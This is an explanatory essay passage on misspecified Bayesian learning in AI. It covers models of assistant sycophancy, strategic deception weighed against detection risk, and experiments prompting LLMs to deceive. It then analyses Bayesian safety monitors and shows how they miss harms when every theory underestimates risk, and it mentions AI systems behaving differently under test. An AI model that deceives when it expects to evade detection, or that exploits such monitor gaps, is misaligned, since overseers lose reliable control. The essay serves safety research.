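The assistant prefers to agree if θ is above 0.5, which happens when *a* is above 75%. Further agreement then raises *a*, so the assistant tends to keep agreeing, and θ approaches 0.6. At that point, its forecast for agreement is exactly right, but it thinks users would approve of only 40% of corrections, when they would approve of 80%. On average, about 21 corrections would be enough for an outsider to favour the truth by 1000 to 1, but the assistant no longer makes any.

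If *a* is below 75%, the assistant tends towards always correcting users, and θ approaches 0.2. Early luck and the prior determine whether it ends up agreeing or correcting. With a uniform prior over θ, the assistant agrees whenever agreement has more points than correction, and agreement's lead follows a random walk. If the assistant breaks ties at random, the probability that it ends up agreeing forever is about 23%. If its prior gives agreement a ten-point lead, the probability that it ends up correcting users is 1.3%.

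For other approval rates, Xu and colleagues find four regimes, plus some borderline cases:

| Users approve of agreement | Users approve of corrections | Long-run behaviour of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Less than half the time | Always agrees |
| Less than half the time | More than half the time | Always corrects |
| More than half the time | More than half the time | Settles on either, depending on its history |
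| Less than half the time | Less than half the time | Settles on neither |

An assistant that knew the true rates would correct users whenever they approved of corrections more often than of agreement. The misspecified assistant is sure to correct them only in the second row. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy isn't enough. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, where a fluent falsehood replaces agreement and a less polished truth replaces correction.

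### Where the 50% borders come from

The borders at 50% depend on the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 100%. If the assistant's hypotheses made them add up to 140% instead, the borders would be at 70%, half of the assumed total. After a long run of agreeing with users and getting 60% approval, the assistant would infer that users approve of 80% of corrections, and it would start to correct them. Always correcting would be the only equilibrium in the example.

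The regimes also occur only if the two rates move in opposite directions. If an assistant thought that some users were more generous with approval than others, but that all of them approved of corrections 20 percentage points more often than of agreement, it would always correct them.

If the assistant treats the two rates as unrelated, its hypothesis class contains the truth, but it can still get stuck. An assistant that expects users to approve of half of all corrections, and sees them approve of 60% of its agreeing answers, has no immediate reason to try a correction. The central bank that never pegged its currency was stuck in the same way. Occasional experiments would be enough to get this assistant unstuck, because each correction would give it evidence about how users respond to corrections. The one-parameter assistant would need more than that. If it corrected 5% of the time, its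 best-fit θ would be 0.58, and it would still prefer to agree. It would have to correct in more than a quarter of its answers before the evidence favoured correction.

So sycophancy can persist without this particular wrong model, but the model makes it much harder to cure.

### Is the cycle really a cycle?

In the last regime, Xu and colleagues describe a "2-cycle". Suppose users approve of 30% of agreeing answers and 40% of corrections. If the assistant only agrees, its data give a θ of 0.3, which favours correction. If it only corrects, its data give a θ of 0.6, which favours agreement, so neither action is an equilibrium by itself.

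This does not mean that the assistant alternates. Like the seller whose best price depended on its past prices, it learns from its whole record, and the record changes slowly. Setting the best-fit θ equal to 0.5 gives

0.3a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.5,

so *a* = 1/3. If the assistant has agreed less often than this, it prefers to agree, and if it has agreed more often, it prefers to correct. The share therefore converges to one third. This mixture is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, although the assistant never settles on one action.

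In the long run, with a uniform prior and random choices at ties, the assistant switches between the two kinds of answer after only about 24% of its answers, whereas strict alternation would mean switching after every one. An observer can predict these frequencies. The assistant could also discover that something is wrong, because it expects 50% approval for both kinds of answer but gets 30% for one and 40% for the other. A literal two-cycle would require it to stay with one action for a long time, forget everything earlier, and only then reconsider.

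### When evidence about risk makes no difference

Xu and colleagues model strategic deception as a gamble. An honest report has a payoff of 10. A deceptive action has a payoff of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected. Deception has the higher expected payoff when the risk of detection is below 45%, since at 45% its expected payoff is 100 × 0.55 − 100 × 0.45 = 10, the same as for honesty. The assistant knows the payoffs but considers only detection risks within some interval.

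Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 10% and the true risk is 90%. Failures push the assistant's estimate up to 10%, where it stops. The assistant keeps deceiving, expecting to earn 80 per attempt but losing 80 on average. An outsider would need only about four attempts to favour the true risk over the assistant's estimate by 1000 to 1, so a check on its forecasts would expose this assistant quickly, unlike the one that always agrees. If the interval lies entirely above 45%, the assistant is always honest, even if the true risk is zero.

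An interval from 10% to 60% contains some estimates that favour honesty and others that favour deception. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but Xu and colleagues call it "brittle alignment" because honest behaviour produces no evidence against a low estimate of the risk. Deception therefore remains *rationalizable*, meaning that the elimination procedure from the earlier sections doesn't rule it out. But that procedure can keep actions that a learner eventually abandons. If the true risk is above 45%, a Bayesian learner that remembers all its attempts can't deceive forever. Continued deception would teach it that the risk is too high, and once it stopped, it would get no new evidence to change its mind.

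As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose *subjective model engineering*, which means designing the assistant so that it cannot hold dangerously optimistic beliefs. One suggestion is a separate module that assesses risk and never outputs a value below a fixed floor. The right floor depends on the payoffs, so the designer would have to know in advance how much the assistant could gain from deception. If the payoff from successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, deception would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%, and a floor of 50% would no longer prevent it.

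### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested six models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 families. They relied on *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the sycophancy experiment, each prompt contained a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose AGREE or CORRECT with the goal of maximising a "User Satisfaction Score". The prompt also listed the model's last ten choices and the score for each.

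The experimenters varied the two approval rates over a 10 × 10 grid and ran each combination ten times, for 50 rounds each. They measured how often the model agreed in the final fifth of each run and how often it switched.

The results broadly matched the four regions. When users mostly approved of corrections and mostly disapproved of agreement, the median rate of agreement was near zero in every family. When the approval rates were reversed, the models agreed almost all the time. Runs varied much more when both approval rates were high or both were low, and switching was most common when both were low.

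But a learner with a correct hypothesis class could produce the same four regions if it had a short memory. Suppose it estimates the two approval rates separately, starts from 50% for each, and remembers ten answers. Once its last ten answers all agree with the user, its estimate for corrections returns to 50%, because it has forgotten every correction. It then keeps agreeing if users approved of more than half of those ten answers, and otherwise tries a correction. The borders are again at 50%, with lock-in when both rates are high and frequent switching when both are low. The experiments therefore don't establish that the models treat approval of one answer as disapproval of the other.

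A ten-answer memory also weakens the lock-in that the theory predicts. If users approve of 60% of agreeing answers, there is a 17% chance that they approve of four or fewer out of ten, and that would lead even the one-parameter assistant to try a correction.

A more direct test would be to have the model estimate both approval rates after every round and check whether they add up to 100%. *BASIL* (2025) uses a related method to study sycophancy. It records a model's probabilities before and after the model sees new information, and compares the later probabilities with those Bayes' rule implies from the earlier ones.

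In the deception experiment, the prompts gave the model its beliefs. One told the model that it was optimistic, that it put the risk of detection below 10%, and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another told it that safety was its highest priority and that the risk was above 90%. The experimenters varied the true risk from 0 to 100%. The optimistic models deceived nearly every time even when detection was almost certain, and the pessimistic ones almost never did even when there was no risk. The theory predicts this result, but a model that was just following its instructions would behave the same way. The experiment doesn't show that a model would form such rigid beliefs without being told to.

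A third prompt told the model to use the observed frequency of detection, limited to a range such as 10% to 60%. These models deceived less as the true risk rose, but often still deceived to some extent when it was above 45%. After ten honest rounds, the history in the prompt no longer contained any failed deception, which may partly explain why.

These experiments also differ from the training that the theory is meant to explain. Xu and colleagues motivate the sycophancy model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes a language model's weights to raise its reward. The experiments replace the weight changes with a growing prompt, on the assumption that in-context learning works like Bayesian updating.

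### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this assumption with the martingale property. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and forecasts the next one. It then generates further flips itself and makes a new forecast after each. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian that treats the order of flips as irrelevant must keep the same forecast on average.

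The models, which ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-4, mostly passed when they invented 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed in some cases. They failed more often with 100 invented flips, and most also failed when the data were draws from a normal distribution.

Failing the test is a different problem from misspecification, because a Bayesian with only wrong hypotheses would still pass, and Berk's theorem could still describe its long-run beliefs. The theorem doesn't apply if a model's updates don't follow Bayes' rule at all. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model isn't Bayesian, since a Bayesian that suspects the coin's bias is changing could also forecast later flips differently.

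In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, then stabilized. Most of the drift disappeared when they started with five answers the model had given independently. A stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

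A model can violate Bayes' rule and still forecast well. Reordering the same examples often changes a language model's forecast, which can't happen with an exact Bayesian that considers order irrelevant. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure how much log loss such departures from Bayes add. After 256 binary observations, two Qwen2.5 models lost only about 0.014 and 0.008 nats per forecast more than a Bayesian, which is less than the excess loss from giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. These figures are for forecasts blended with a 1% share of uniform guessing. If gaps of this size persisted, the total excess loss would grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the models would not have the Bayesian's guarantee over long sequences.

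Evidence on whether larger models update their beliefs better is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters received the results of 100 coin flips one at a time. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Tempering by a fixed power can't explain this overshooting, because it doesn't change where beliefs concentrate.

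### What reasoning changes

More recent models can often apply Bayes' rule correctly if they reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented classification problem with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the probabilities of all the results. Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior.

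In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian's performance.

These results show that such models can update by Bayes' rule when the prompt gives them the hypotheses. In Xu and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the prompt gave no hypotheses, so a model had to supply its own. Even if it updated perfectly, it could have used either one parameter or two.

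Training can also make a model's behaviour more Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied a model that recommends flights to a user whose preferences it must infer from earlier choices. Before training on the task, the model matched an ideal Bayesian's recommendation about as often as a random choice among the three flights would. It matched in 69% of cases after training on the user's true choices, and in 84% after training on the Bayesian's recommendations. The order of the evidence did not significantly affect either trained model's accuracy. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, reviews the earlier conflicting results and suggests that the training data and the prompt design can both cause departures from Bayes' rule. A result from one model or task therefore may not hold for another.

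Language models also often fail to act optimally on their own beliefs, although Berk–Nash equilibrium requires agents to do so. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play repeated games and decoded their estimates of the opponent's strategy from their internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than the models' verbal reports, but gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds. Choosing the best action for the decoded estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The models also favoured certain action labels regardless of the payoffs, so the labels themselves could affect the results of any experiment where the choices are called AGREE and CORRECT.

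Models may also side with users without learning from approval scores. In another part of their study, Samanta and colleagues asked models to predict how an online community would judge a person's conduct in a dispute. Models that talked with that person in a simulated conversation were more favourable to them than models that only read the same evidence. Nobody scored the answers during the conversation, so a tally of past approval can't explain the difference.

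## A safety monitor that relies on a Bayesian world model

A *safety monitor* checks each action that an AI system proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. To judge an action that nobody has tried, it needs a world model, which represents how the environment responds to actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose basing numerical safety guarantees on such models. What they call *guaranteed safe AI* has three parts:

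- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, according to the world model.

One proposed example is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The system checks that the risk from each sequence is below a conservative limit.

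The guarantee is only as good as the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues say the model must cover every future effect that matters for the specification, though it may leave out everything else. Where feasible, it must also err towards overstating danger. It should be open to human auditors and represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that no single probability can express. Because human behaviour is especially hard to model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours, much like the imprecise hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism.

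They accept that the model may still be wrong. In their simplest treatment, it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, so a policy that provably meets the specification according to the model meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The value of ε has to come from outside the model, because a posterior only compares the hypotheses in its class with one another.

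### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study a verifier whose world model is a Bayesian posterior over hypotheses, which they call "theories". They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member foresees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct one. Their rules apply this idea only to theories that the data have not made implausible.

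If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the rule picks the theory with the largest value of

posterior probability × probability of harm,

and adopts that theory's probability of harm. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.95 and puts the chance of harm at 0.001, and another has 0.05 and puts it at 0.1. The products are 0.00095 and 0.005, so the rule's estimate is 0.1, whereas the posterior average is only about 0.006. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability one, there comes a time after which the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

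The proof uses the true theory twice. By Doob's theorem, a true theory with positive prior probability eventually has a higher posterior than any other theory on a countable list. The rule can also pick the true theory, so if it picks a different one, that theory's product must be at least as large. Since that theory has a lower posterior, its probability of harm must be higher. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

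Bengio and colleagues note that if the hypothesis class excludes the truth, the best-fit set takes the true theory's place. If that set has only one member, the same argument bounds only the harm that theory predicts, and the real harm may be much greater.

An AI system that acts on what it has learned produces dependent data, and the true theory may then never come out ahead. Bengio and colleagues prove instead that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The reciprocal of its posterior is a supermartingale under the true process, so it is unlikely ever to grow by a factor of 1/δ. This leads to a second rule:

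1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it.
3. Adopt the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

If four theories have posteriors of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and α is 0.005 (0.5%), the rule keeps the first three. The third has 0.9% of the combined posterior of the top three, but the fourth has only 0.1% of the combined posterior of all four. A danger that only the fourth theory predicts therefore has no effect on the estimate.

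If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule always keeps the true theory, so its estimate is never too low for any action at any time. For a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.0005. If the truth is outside the class, its prior is zero and no positive α qualifies. A simpler bound in the paper skips the ranking and divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ times the true theory's prior, so in this case it would divide by zero. Bengio and colleagues use the tied coin to show what can happen without the assumption.

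When the class does contain the truth, a cautious monitor can protect against a danger that can't be learned from the data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so until then the data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the rule very probably keeps both theories until the records are first wrong. A monitor that counts tampering with the records as harm could therefore block the first attempt.

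### A test with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add to an action's average reward. The monitor gives each of the 1,024 possible lists the same prior probability, so its hypotheses always include the true one. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous.

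The results, from 10,000 episodes, depended strongly on α. With α close to zero, the monitor rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a monitor that averaged over the posterior. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the experiment violates, was about as conservative as the other rule with a low α. A 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the monitor overcautious.

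The cautious estimate was at or above the true probability more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, this was mostly because of the safer actions. The monitor usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The limit on acceptable risk mattered too. Even when the monitor used the true probabilities, many explosions occurred if it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion is 93%.

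### When every theory underestimates the harm

The experiment didn't include a monitor whose hypotheses are all wrong. Suppose such a monitor has two theories about an action the AI system takes in a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps. The chance of harm is 0.001 under one theory and 0.01 under the other, but the true chance is 0.05. The monitor blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm above 0.02.

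The highest estimate among the theories kept is at most 0.01 for any value of α, so the monitor allows the action. Harm then occurs about once in 200,000 steps, while the more pessimistic theory implies a rate of once in a million.

Data from the rare state can only shift probability from the value 0.001 to the value 0.01. Each visit raises the log odds in favour of 0.01 by 0.107 nats on average. It therefore takes about 65 visits, or 650,000 steps, to favour 0.01 by 1000 to 1, and the estimate is still 0.01 after that.

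Data from ordinary states can even lower the estimate. Suppose the theory with the 0.001 estimate describes ordinary states slightly better than the other theory, by an average of 0.0001 nats per step. Data from the rare state favour the other theory, but by only 0.00001 nats per step on average, because the system seldom visits that state. The posterior therefore concentrates on the theory with the lower estimate, as Berk's theorem implies. With an α of 0.001 and even starting odds, the rule would drop the theory with the higher estimate after about 77,000 steps on average, and the estimate would fall to 0.001. By then the system would have visited the rare state only about eight times, probably without any harm.

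The monitor's error shows up in the data, unlike the overconfident worker's, but only faintly. Forecasting 0.01 instead of 0.05 adds 0.041 nats of log loss per visit. Averaged over all steps, that is only 0.000004 nats, so a check of the monitor's overall accuracy would almost certainly miss the error.

### Scientist AI

The Bayesian oracle has since become part of a larger proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes *Scientist AI*, a system with a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. One of its three intended uses is as a guardrail for other AI systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, explains that the design limits a system's ability to act and its pursuit of goals, but not its intelligence.

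*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the predictor at the centre of this design. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. To keep it from imitating people's goals, the training data present most text as something a person said and state only things like measurements and proofs as plain facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

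The main theorem concerns predictors that would cause a specified harm even with a guardrail in place:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, under the random distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training selects for such a pattern. They have not measured either number.

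This theorem addresses hidden goals, but it would not help with the rare state, because its chance of harm is calculated from the posterior instead of the true process. A predictor that matched the two-theory monitor's posterior perfectly would report a risk of at most 0.01, and that answer would be correct by the theorem's standard. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that it does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

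The argument for the predictor's accuracy assumes that at least one causal model in the class is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the class includes anything expressible in language, mathematics or computer code of any length, which covers every known scientific model. Such a broad class makes the assumption far more plausible than it is for a monitor with two theories, but it also makes the exact posterior intractable, so any real predictor has to approximate it.

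The accuracy result also concerns typical questions. As training continues, the share of questions on which the predictor is confident but the posterior is not tends to zero. At any finite stage, that share may still include the questions about a state that accounts for only one question in 10,000.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

A monitor that guards another AI system also has to anticipate what that system will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an outsider can learn about this from watching the system. They make three main assumptions:

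- The agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some causal model of its environment.
- The model is *grounded*, which means that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every available decision in the environment where the outsider watches.
- The outsider knows those probabilities, including how much utility each decision brings.

Even then, the outsider may be unable to predict what the agent will do somewhere new, because different causal models can fit the same data. In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A always works and B works half the time. The system will now treat people who also take a drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

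The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The agent's model could imply that B would work for all of them and A for none. A would then succeed in 40% of cases and B in 20% + 60% = 80%, so A's advantage would be −0.4. If the model implied the reverse, A's advantage would be 0.8. The outsider therefore can't rule out either treatment, even though A looks like the obvious choice.

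The general bound for this kind of change is

believed advantage of A ≥ P(level and success under A) + P(level and failure under B) − 1,

where "level" means that a patient's blood pressure is already at the new value without the drug. Here it gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If the bound is above zero, the agent will not choose B. With the same success rates, this would happen if more than two thirds of patients already had that level. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so when it is below zero, some grounded model makes B the better choice. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range.

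If the outsider and the agent know only that some part of the environment has changed, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Knowing something about the new environment helps. Suppose the new patients are older and 90% of them have that blood pressure level, for reasons nobody knows. The lower limit on A's advantage is then about −0.55, which is still too low to predict the choice but higher than the −1 that applies with no information.

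Weaker assumptions about the agent also widen the range. For the patients who take the drug, allowing the agent's probabilities to be off by a total of 10 percentage points lowers the limit from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent is pursuing its own idea of health, and that idea counts at least 90% of the successful treatments as successes, the limit is −0.64. If the outsider knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the observed utility, the agent's behaviour gives no basis for a prediction.

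Even in the familiar environment, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider a decision fair if a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are fair in this sense, so observers can never rule that belief out. Behaviour reveals more about the agent's beliefs about harm. In the medical example, A works for 60% of all patients and B for 40%. The agent might believe that choosing A over B harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients, for whom only B would have worked.

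Grounding is a strong assumption for an agent with a wrong model. The overconfident worker's model is wrong about the effort levels the worker avoids, so it isn't grounded and these bounds don't apply to it. Bellot and colleagues' analysis also requires data on every decision, which an agent produces only if it explores.

### What the replies would have to establish

The most direct reply to the rare-state example is to widen the class to include a theory that puts the chance of harm at 0.05. That theory need not be right about anything else. As long as the rule keeps it, the estimate is at least 0.05 and the monitor blocks the action, even if no harm has occurred yet. A defender of this approach would have to show that the class contains a pessimistic enough theory for every dangerous situation, and that data from ordinary situations will not push that theory below the cutoff. The theorem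 for dependent data rules out such a drop only for the true theory.

A wider class also leaves less prior probability for each theory. With a million equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00000005. The rule then keeps many more theories, some of which may fit all the data but predict harm where there is none. Bengio and colleagues listed this overcaution as an open problem in 2024 and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

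Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI system could hardly carry out complicated and dangerous plans unless it could predict their results. This is a reason to think that an accurate model can exist, but it doesn't show that the monitor has one, or that the monitor's model is accurate in the situations a dangerous system would exploit. They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because critics can then look for the missing theory.

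A conservative margin would also have worked in the example at first. If the monitor multiplied its estimates by five, 0.01 would become 0.05 and it would block the action. But once ordinary data had eliminated the pessimistic theory, the estimate would be only 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, and the monitor would allow the action. Justifying a margin requires an upper limit on how far the surviving theories can underestimate harm in the situations that matter. The margins Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper cover a different error, the gap between the predictor and the exact posterior. If that gap is at most 0.005 and the predictor outputs 0.01, the posterior probability is at most 0.015, but the true chance of harm can still be 0.05.

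Testing the model on new data can expose the error if the tests reach the rare state. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many harm-free trials a safety claim needs, and the number is inversely proportional to the rate of harm. Keeping the chance of wrongly certifying the system below 5% takes 299 trials for a harm rate of 1% and 59 trials for a harm rate of 5%. Ordinary operation would take about 590,000 steps to visit the rare state 59 times. A tester who could create the state deliberately would need 59 trials and would see about three cases of harm on average.

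The tester would have to know which states to create, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently. If the harm is too serious to risk in a real trial, the tester needs a simulator, which is another world model that may contain the same error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs during operation that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. In the example, the first sign would be the harm itself, and one case would not be strong evidence. If the true chance were 0.01, three or more cases would occur in 60 visits with a probability of about 2%, so a check at the 5% level would raise the alarm after roughly three cases. For a harm that must never happen, the check is useful only if the same flaw in the model also causes errors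 in harmless predictions early enough for someone to act.
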